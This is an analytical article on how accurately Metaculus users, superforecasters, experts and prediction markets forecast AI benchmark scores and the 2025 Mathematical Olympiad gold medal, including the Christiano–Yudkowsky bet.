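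"Near chance" was therefore too harsh a description, but it was closer to the truth than Metaculus suggested in its reply. It fits the Metaculus Prediction less well, whether Metaculus's published figure (0.182) or Grilo's (0.160) is right.

### Why continuous questions are a clearer test

A yes-or-no question provides very little information about how accurate a forecast was. If the community forecasts 60% and the event doesn't happen, the score is the same whether AI missed the target narrowly or by a decade. A continuous question records how far off the forecast was, so 88 continuous questions provide more information than 88 yes-or-no questions would.

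Luck is also a much less plausible explanation for the continuous results. When Metaculus resampled its resolved questions to see how much the score could vary, the community did as badly as the baseline in less than 0.1% of the samples. Resampling does not remove the problem of related questions, but the margin is wide enough to hold even if many of the questions are related.

One might suspect that the baseline was too easy. If question writers set absurdly wide ranges, with the plausible answers bunched in the middle, anyone with common sense would beat an even spread. The baseline's own score is some evidence against this. Suppose the result falls at a fraction o of the way along the range. The even spread then has a CRPS of

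(o³ + (1 − o)³) / 3

which is 0.083 if the result is exactly in the middle and 0.333 if it is at either end. Results scattered evenly along the range would give an average of 0.167, and the actual figure was 0.172. The results, then, did not bunch in the middle.

The raw scores don't support Metaculus's conclusion that its users did "considerably better" on continuous questions than on yes-or-no ones, because they depend on the width of each question's range. Metaculus rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1 before scoring. If a user predicts a benchmark score of exactly 50% and the result is 60%, the CRPS is 0.10 on a question with a range of 0% to 100%, but 0.25 on one with a range of 40% to 80%. Only the comparison with the baseline means much, and the continuous forecasts did beat the baseline by a wider margin.

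The continuous questions also revealed that the community's ranges were too narrow, a weakness the yes-or-no questions had hidden. Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had noticed this two years earlier in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021). Of the 16 numerical questions about AI progress he looked at, about eight should have had results within the community's middle 50% range, but only two did. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 attempts. Progress was faster than forecast in eight of the 14 misses and slower in six.

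Narrow ranges explain why, in the table above, the Metaculus Prediction is better than the community's on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on continuous ones. Metaculus told a commenter under the post that the community had been overconfident on its worst continuous AI questions, and that extremising had made this worse. The gap between the two aggregates is wider on the log score, which penalises confident misses more heavily. The community scored 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.842 (higher is better).

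### Too fast or too slow?

Prieto tested whether Metaculus users expected too much AI progress or too little. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away and prize money for accurate forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Prieto took the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed and found the percentile where the actual result fell. For an unbiased forecaster, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they are mostly high, AI has progressed faster than expected.

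Over all 69 questions the percentiles were spread about evenly, so there was no sign of bias. The overall result concealed errors in opposite directions:

| Type of question | Examples | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on machine-learning tests | Too low |
| Compute | Chip performance per dollar, total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high |
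| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield by a given date | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

The crowd was too cautious on the benchmark questions, which measured AI progress most directly. Prieto had good reasons to be wary of the broader conclusion that AI systems improved faster than the crowd expected while investment and public attention lagged behind. The fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics chips at all, so their total power is weak evidence about AI. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend mainly on the timing of conference deadlines.

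These forecasts were poor by the site's standards. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. A score of zero matches an even spread of probability, and higher is better. If these are natural logarithms, the AI forecasts typically put about twice as much probability around the true answer as an even spread would, and the site's forecasts overall put almost nine times as much. About 30% of the AI forecasts did worse than an even spread. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance", while Metaculus had written that it "robustly" outperformed its baselines.

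Those verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the crowd often had a reasonable idea of the answer but was far too confident in it. Prieto used the log score and the extremised aggregate, which together are hard on forecasts with narrow ranges. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With ranges of the right width, results should fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

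The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 can't show that people forecast AI worse than other subjects, because the questions were different. Prieto thought the AI questions might be harder, or that forecasters might have taken less care over them despite the prizes. Closing questions later would not have helped much, since accuracy did not depend on how long before resolution they closed. More forecasters would not have helped much either, since questions with close to 100 forecasters were forecast no more accurately than those with 25.

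An earlier set of AI questions had gone better. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a series on a separate part of its site, with forecasts from a mix of its top users and AI safety experts. Prieto found an average log score of 1.766 on the 11 continuous questions that had resolved, and no evidence of bias on those or on the 23 yes-or-no questions. There was weak evidence that the yes-or-no forecasts were underconfident. The better results can't be credited to the select group of forecasters, because 11 questions are too few and nobody gave the same questions to the wider community for comparison.

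Dillon's audit found a different bias on yes-or-no questions. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of 41 AI developments would happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. If the probabilities were accurate and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been about 2.5%. Since AI developments tend to speed up or stall together, Dillon treated this as weak evidence that the community expected too much progress.

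Some of these developments failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. On one question, no one seemed to have attempted the task. On another, a system met the technical standard, but its developers had not submitted the work to a journal as the criteria required. The yes-or-no questions were also short, with a median length of 77 days. A benchmark score can rise through progress at any lab, but a yes-or-no question often requires a particular thing to be done, documented and published within weeks. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Prieto's benchmark result. The crowd seems to have underestimated the general pace of improvement and overestimated how quickly specific events would follow.

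### Scores since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of Metaculus's AI questions that resolved between 2024 and 2026. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closest, though it studies whether language models' errors have spread to human forecasters. On its 568 yes-or-no questions, which covered all subjects and resolved from 2019 to 2025, the community's Brier score was 0.084. Spiro also sorted some of the questions by subject and compared the average forecast with the share of events that happened. The community's probabilities on technology questions were on average 25 percentage points too high for those that resolved before ChatGPT's release, an error in the same direction as the one Dillon found, and 8 points too low for those that resolved afterwards.

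Metaculus users seem to have gone from overestimating technology to underestimating it, but the samples are tiny, with 16 technology questions in the first period and eight in the second, not all of them about AI. If one of the eight had resolved "no" instead of "yes", the average error would have moved by 12.5 points and the forecasts would have looked too high again. Spiro suggests that Metaculus users may have learned to correct for the overconfidence of AI models in a field they know well, but accepts that the change may be noise.

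Much of the recent scoring on Metaculus measures how well AI systems forecast events in general, rather than how well people forecast AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports, for example, that a bot using a Claude model ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the site's Spring 2026 Cup. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still recommending tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with systematic tracking of which kinds of forecaster do best.

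Without such tracking, it is unclear whether Metaculus users still underestimate progress on benchmarks. Another group of forecasters no longer did in 2025. The median answers to the AI Futures Project's survey for that year were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

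## Benchmark forecasts by superforecasters and experts, 2021 to 2025

Other forecasters, like Metaculus users, underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays users for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and the system must work out the answer itself. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks test video recognition and the classification of images subtly altered to fool the system.

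| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% range. When the contest opened, the record on MATH was 6.9%, and the crowd expected it to rise to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found these forecasts surprisingly bold, but Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached 50.3% in the first year.

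Google released that result on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The size of the first-year miss is therefore partly due to the timing of the release. But the crowd had not expected such a score until 2025, so it had misjudged the pace of progress regardless of the release date.

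The crowd's errors may be partly due to weak incentives, since an average participant stood to win only about $20 per question, and to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. However, Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict what the MATH record would be in 2026. Samotsvety could enter any range, but gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would exceed Minerva's 2022 score.

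Forecasters had reasons to expect slow progress on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that larger models did only slightly better on the benchmark, and suggested that substantial progress would need new algorithms. But few teams had tried MATH yet, and on LAMBADA, an older test in which a system guesses the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within a year. When a benchmark is new, forecasters have little evidence of how fast scores will rise, so they should give wide ranges.

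### The second round

Forecasters had until August 14, 2022 to predict the benchmark scores for June 2023. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, gives the median forecasts on Hypermind and Metaculus at the time and the recent pace of progress. Readers can use these figures to compare both platforms' medians with two mechanical forecasts, one that the record would not change and one that it would keep rising by the same number of points per month.

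| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change since June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Same monthly gain as before | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | about 83% |
| Actual result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's forecasters had tripled their 2021 forecast of 21% for MATH, and the result fell within their new range. They expected a gain of only five points on MMLU, and the result again fell far outside their range.

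Steinhardt had pointed out in July that 72.5% looked too low. The record on MMLU belonged to DeepMind's Chinchilla, which scored 67.5% overall but only 54.9% on the 19 subjects in science and mathematics. Minerva scored about 75% on those 19. A model as good as the better of the two in every subject would therefore gain

(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. The crowd's median for a whole year of progress was lower than the score that two existing models could already have reached between them.

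Steinhardt based an initial forecast for MATH on the trend in scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month. Because progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, Steinhardt assumed 60% of that pace and got an estimate of 71%, less than two points from the result. Steinhardt then combined this estimate with others, including the Metaculus median, so the published forecast was not independent of Metaculus.

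Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks Metaculus slightly ahead of Steinhardt and describes both as well calibrated. Two questions are too few to establish either claim, especially since GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the MATH record. Anyone who expected a model that strong by June 2023 was likely to do well on both questions.

A commenter who had forecast on Hypermind thought its users knew less about AI than other crowds. The site also displayed the current record, which may have drawn uninformed forecasters towards low numbers. The same commenter had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did so declined to forecast that question, an example of how some of the people who know most about a coming result are not free to forecast it.

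The MATH score also depends on what counts as a fair attempt. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs had scored 84.3%, almost 15 points above the June result. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether that would count, because human contestants are not allowed to use calculators and many competition problems become easy for someone who can test a thousand answers by computer.

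### The benchmark questions in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overlapped with Hypermind's second round. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. Later, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team to argue and forecast again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the organisers also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

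Around July 2022, when most participants made their first forecasts, the superforecasters saw only a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH record would exceed 55%. Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had missed the news or run out of time, while the AI experts may have heard about it before their deadline. By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a good deal. One participant cited the first Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

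The experts' final median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%. In August 2023 Steinhardt could not yet check these forecasts, so he compared them with newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. On that basis he ranked the experts above the superforecasters, and both above Hypermind. This reversed his guess from a year earlier, based on hallway conversations, that researchers underestimated progress even more than generalist forecasters did. He suggests that experts do better when they write down numbers and have some money at stake.

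The 2025 accuracy review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, confirms that the experts did better on benchmarks. It gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups also thought an early gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was unlikely. Including that question brings the averages to 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

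The benchmark questions asked for a score, so each of these percentages is presumably the chance a group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. As with the percentiles in Prieto's audit, a well-calibrated group's percentages would spread evenly between 0% and 100%, averaging about 50%. On the three benchmarks, the experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%.

If the three results were independent, a well-calibrated group would have all of its figures at or below 43.5%, as the experts did, about 8% of the time, and at or below 20.1%, as the superforecasters did, less than 1% of the time. But benchmark results tend to rise together, and if these three always did, those chances would be 44% and 20%. Bad luck could therefore explain the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' forecasts look too low, but three related benchmarks are not enough to prove a lasting bias.

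Their ranges did at least contain the results. The 7.2% figure puts the MMLU result just below the superforecasters' 95th percentile. Metaculus users had given the score an even chance of exceeding that percentile.

### Why the groups were equally accurate overall

Across all 38 resolved questions, the experts' advantage disappears. The institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between one participant and the average. Two equally skilled groups of 80 or 90 people would often differ by nearly that much by chance, and the institute found no statistically significant difference.

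The 38 questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI progress. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen. Anyone who gave those events a low probability scored well, so these questions could show little difference between the groups.

On climate technology the superforecasters were closer to the truth, though not close:

| Question about 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
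|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which is probably part of why the two groups tied overall. For benchmark scores, the experts' lead on those questions is a better guide than the overall result, although there were few benchmarks.

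The climate results also count against general pessimism about technology as an explanation for the AI errors. Pessimistic superforecasters should have underestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture too, but they overestimated the amount of carbon captured by a factor of 32, and the experts overestimated it by a factor of 60.

Forecasters sometimes expect too little from energy technology. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes a systematic comparison of earlier cost forecasts with actual costs. The forecasts underestimated progress and predicted costs that were too high. The direction of the error seems to depend on the technology. One possible reason is that a single new model can raise a benchmark score immediately, while cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture require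 companies to finance and build plants, but two climate questions are too few to test that idea.

### "No change", trends and medians

Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat two simple algorithms that used only past values of whatever the question measured. One algorithm predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend.

Both did well partly because of the kinds of questions used. On a question about whether some rare disaster will happen within two years, the "no change" answer amounts to 0%, which gets a perfect Brier score of zero if the disaster does not happen. A person who sensibly gives a 5% chance scores 0.0025, and a more worried person who gives 20% scores 0.04. The algorithm therefore gets the best score every time until a disaster happens, when it gets the worst possible score on that question. It also does well on quantities that change slowly.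 Few companies were capturing carbon from the air in 2022, and assuming that this would continue was far more accurate than either group's median forecast.

The same assumption would have been a poor guide to AI, since it was less accurate than Hypermind's crowd on both benchmarks in the June 2023 forecasts. Extending the trend was more accurate than Hypermind on MMLU, with an error of 4.5 points compared with 13.9. But it overshot on MATH by 15.5 points, and at the same pace the projected score would have passed 100% before the end of 2023. Trend extrapolation is a useful check on a benchmark forecast if the forecaster allows for the 100% ceiling.

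The individuals' weak results do not mean that the tournament's participants lacked skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is about the gap between an average participant and one near the bottom 3%. Some participants may have struggled to sustain their effort, however. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament, one wrote that everything took longer than expected and that their motivation faded as a result. This person had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and had forgotten most of the reasoning by the time teammates commented, often more than a week later.

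Taking the median forecast helped much more than choosing between the groups. It improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile and more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that they beat a forecast that continued the trend.

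Taking the median forecast did not help when most forecasters erred in the same direction. Hypermind's first MATH forecast combined dozens of opinions and still missed by almost 38 points.

The institute had also hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust. So far it has not, because participants who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than those who did badly. Karger and colleagues also report that the more worried and less worried participants did little to change each other's views in four months of argument.

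### Forecasts since the tournament

Later panels knew about these misses but still did not expect rapid gains on every benchmark. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the LEAP panel's median forecasts were again low by the institute's own description, although panelists disagreed widely. On the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

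Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, part of the next generation of models, had done it by April 2025, only months after the survey. This error was larger than most of those in the XPT.

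By contrast, forecasters overestimated what novices could do in the laboratory with AI's help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a 2025 trial in which novices attempted three basic laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to language models would complete all three, but 5% did. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, while the virologists' median was 40%.

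With only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Still, the trial suggests that higher forecasts for AI are not always more accurate. A model can match specialists on a written test without making an untrained person competent in the lab. The virologists' forecast was also high largely because they overrated the novices themselves. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices with only the internet would succeed, but 7% did.

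## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems and write full proofs. A perfect score is 42. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal that year. XPT participants, Metaculus users, Manifold traders and two well-known writers on AI risk had all made forecasts for this milestone in 2021 or 2022. No other milestone comes so close to allowing a direct comparison of the different kinds of forecaster.

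### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, has long warned that AI could end humanity. In autumn 2021 they publicly debated how AI would progress. Christiano expected AI's abilities and economic effects to grow smoothly, if very fast. Yudkowsky summed up his view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply".

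Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on. Both forecast the next few years by extending current trends, so they seldom disagreed about what would happen in that period. Christiano offered to bet that the world economy would grow very rapidly before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet only when the world was about to end. The Olympiad was one of the few questions they disagreed on that would be resolved soon.

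In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the human time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth. Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance that AI would be technically able to win gold by the end of 2025. They took most of their rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by AI researchers for an AI attempt at gold, but dropped its requirement that the AI be open source.

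They staked credit as forecasters instead of money. Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits.

Christiano had started much lower, at about 1% for gold in 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025. He then looked through ten years of past papers. He could imagine a machine winning gold on two of them, and thought gold would be tough but possible on four and unlikely on the other four. Contestants sometimes win gold with only four correct solutions, and some geometry and algebra problems can be solved by mechanical methods. An AI could also try several contests and would need only one easy paper. He still thought hard combinatorics problems, which often need an idea specific to the problem, were out of reach.

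Yudkowsky thought one good idea might greatly improve theorem-proving programs, as tree search guided by neural networks had done for the Go program AlphaGo. He also distrusted confident claims that something would not happen for four or five years. He thought people could rule out a development at most about two years ahead, and that sceptics keep saying "not for years" until shortly before it happens. Christiano replied that how far ahead people can safely rule something out depends on how long and solid the trend is, and that theorem proving had almost no trend to extend. He therefore relied mostly on how hard the problems looked to a former contestant.

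Other LessWrong users disagreed just as widely. One gave gold a 30% chance, based on intuition. Another, who worked with robots, said in 2022 that no AI would win gold by 2030, but declined to bet on it. A juror from another elite mathematics contest argued that Christiano's two forecasts were too close together, because an AI could get enough points for gold from geometry and the easier problems without being able to solve the hardest one. The outcome roughly matched this argument, as both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth.

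Christiano confirmed that he had lost on gold. Before the 2025 contest, he had explained his low forecast in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the Manifold market tied to the bet. He wrote that people tend to overrate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of Christiano's that Yudkowsky most disagreed with. Christiano also thought that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

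### Gradual or sudden progress

Christiano said in advance that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. He also warned that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so even a sudden jump there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

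Progress towards the gold medal looks steady in some ways and sudden in others. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard, with 28 points, using systems specialised for mathematics. The programmer Simon Willison notes that staff first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later a single language model kept to the time limit and solved one more problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who places the IMO last in a series of tests whose problems take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes. OpenAI's researchers also said, however, that the result depended on a new technique and surprised many of their colleagues.

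The winning models were also general-purpose language models from the most heavily funded part of AI, rather than products of a breakthrough in a neglected area of theorem proving. Christiano's forecast for competition mathematics was too low, and Yudkowsky's was better. The result is weak evidence either way on the larger question of how AI will develop.

### The forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by July 2025, and its domain experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups made their forecasts a few months after Christiano wrote down the bet.

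Metaculus users forecast a harder event, because *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* requires developers to release the AI before the contest starts, which neither Google nor OpenAI did. Users predict a date instead of a probability. In October 2024 their lower quartile was March 2025 and their median was July 2026, which implies a 25% to 50% chance of the event happening by the end of 2025. On July 4, 2025 the median was June 2026, according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

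Manifold had two main markets. One followed the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, and the other, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. Traders in the second market put the chance of gold at 65% in September 2024 and 38% shortly before the contest.

In the table, a lower log score is better. The Metaculus scores are calculated as if the forecasts had been about any AI, which makes Metaculus users look somewhat less accurate than they were.

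| Date | Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Metaculus (open-source AI) | 8% | 2.53 |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | at least 16% | 1.83 or less |
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% | 2.53 |
| February 2022 | Manifold, bet market | 58%, then 40% | 0.54, then 0.92 |
| June–October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 3.77 |
| June–October 2022 | XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 2.45 |
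| July 25, 2024 | Manifold, bet market | 69% | 0.37 |
| September 2024 | Manifold, 2025 paper only | 65% | 0.43 |
| October 2024 | Metaculus (open-source AI) | 25% to 50% | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| July 4, 2025 | Metaculus (open-source AI) | under 50% | over 0.69 |
| About July 9, 2025 | Manifold, 2025 paper only | 38% | 0.97 |
| July 12, 2025 | Manifold, bet market | 45% | 0.80 |

Among the forecasts from 2021 and 2022, Manifold's traders did best and the superforecasters worst, with the experts, Christiano and Metaculus users close together in between. Manifold's early lead deserves little weight because the market was new, people were betting play money, and a single reader of Christiano's post pushed the price from 58% to 40%. That reader thought even 40% was too high but did not want to lock up more money for years.

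Mowshowitz reprints a series of median dates, apparently from the Metaculus question, that moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 in July 2022. The XPT's superforecasters gave their 2.3% in the months around July 2022. The 2029 median doesn't show what chance Metaculus users gave to 2025, but it makes a figure as low as 2.3% look unlikely.

Some people working in the field also made low forecasts. Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad effort, recalled that in 2021 he had predicted for Steinhardt, then his PhD supervisor, that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025. He had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

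One event can't show whether any of these forecasters was well calibrated. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to many unrelated events, about one in 43 of them should happen, and this could have been one of those. The experts gave this outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6% against 2.3%), and Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. The result therefore favours the experts and Yudkowsky, but it would favour a forecaster who gives every event 99% even more.

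The models were also lucky in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Problem three was unusually easy. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years. If both models had failed to solve a harder third problem, they would have scored about 28 and might have missed gold, although the organisers might also have set a lower boundary. If no AI had won gold in 2025, the superforecasters would have had the best log score, at 0.02, compared with 0.08 for Christiano, 0.17 for Yudkowsky and 0.60 for Manifold traders at their July price of 45%.

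### Why traders doubted it in July 2025

Traders were more confident a year before the gold medals than in the week of the contest. In July 2024, the probability on Manifold's market for the bet jumped after a leaked report of DeepMind's silver-level result, and again when the company confirmed it. The probability later reached about 85%, according to a commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a July 2025 LessWrong discussion, and then fell as the deadline approached without a gold.

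Tests of public models gave traders reason to doubt that an AI would win gold. In spring 2025, leading language models scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps select the American team. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% a few weeks later. These models had learned to find numerical answers, which software can check automatically during training, but were still poor at writing proofs.

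One specialist was more confident than the market. In Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the contest, Greg Burnham gave a 70% chance of gold to AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs. He reasoned that it had solved four problems in 2024 and could win gold if the exam contained at most one hard combinatorics problem. The exam did suit AI, as he had hoped, but the gold medals went to language models, which he had not expected to master proofs so soon. His log score of 0.36 therefore overstates how good his reasoning was.

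After the contest, the testing group MathArena ran public models on the new problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, and MathArena's verdict was "Not Even Bronze", as Gadgil (2025) reports in *AI for Mathematics*. Manifold's price was 45% on July 12, before the contest. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), it was around 40% just before OpenAI's announcement, so the poor scores coincided with a net fall of only about five points, though the price may have dipped further in between. After the announcement, it jumped to 93%.

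A small fall made sense. On July 4, traders in Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* gave only a 12% chance of gold to a model that developers had already published. Suppose the MathArena scores ruled that out completely and revealed nothing about unreleased models. The chance of gold for any AI should then have fallen from 45% to

(0.45 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 37.5%.

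This is only a rough check, because the 12% came from a tiny market and weak public models are also some evidence that private ones are weak. But it suggests that traders did not overreact to the scores. Their larger mistake was to underestimate the labs' unreleased models.

### One result, several resolutions

The same two gold-level scores settled some questions as "yes" and left others at "no" because the resolution criteria differed.

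| Question | Condition that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, bet market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | Yes |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Outsiders can use the model before the contest | No |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | Developers release the AI before the contest | July results did not count |
| Polymarket, gold in 2025 | Either of two named challenges confirms a win | "Yes" last traded at 0.1 cents |

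The Polymarket contract attracted about $1 million in trades. Its rules, which Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* reproduces, relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a prize funded by the trading firm XTX Markets for publicly shared models. People who bought "yes" because they expected a lab to reach gold were right about AI but still held nearly worthless contracts. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the same two bodies and offered "yes" at 30 cents in spring 2025. Around then, a Manifold user noticed that real-money prices were near 30% and Manifold's near 70%. Another user suggested that the real-money contracts were probably about open-source AI. The gap therefore can't show that people with money at stake were more sceptical about AI's abilities.

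Polymarket's contract for 2026 had the same resolution sources, yet "yes" was trading at 82 cents in June 2026, according to Struct. The contract had only 99 traders, who may have expected the two challenges to certify a win this time or may not have read the rules closely.

Whether a public model had already reached gold depended on how much help it was allowed. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems by repeatedly checking and correcting its own proofs, compared with a baseline score of 31.6%. The creator of the Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* still resolved it "no", objecting that the researchers had given the model hints after the solutions were public, but promised to pay "yes" bettors double their lost winnings if the same prompts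 and models came near gold in 2026.

Other entries took too long to qualify under Christiano's rules, which allowed four and a half hours for each day's problems and set no limit on computing power. The start-up Harmonic produced formal proofs for five problems, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that formal systems needed days to find their solutions.

Grading could have caused a dispute as well. IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results depend heavily on the conditions, such as whether a team submits only the best of many attempts or stays silent after a failure. Christiano had already said he would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, but would not let a company make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won. Google's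 score was officially confirmed, so the bet did not depend on OpenAI's marking.

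## Predictions made on Reddit, LessWrong and blogs

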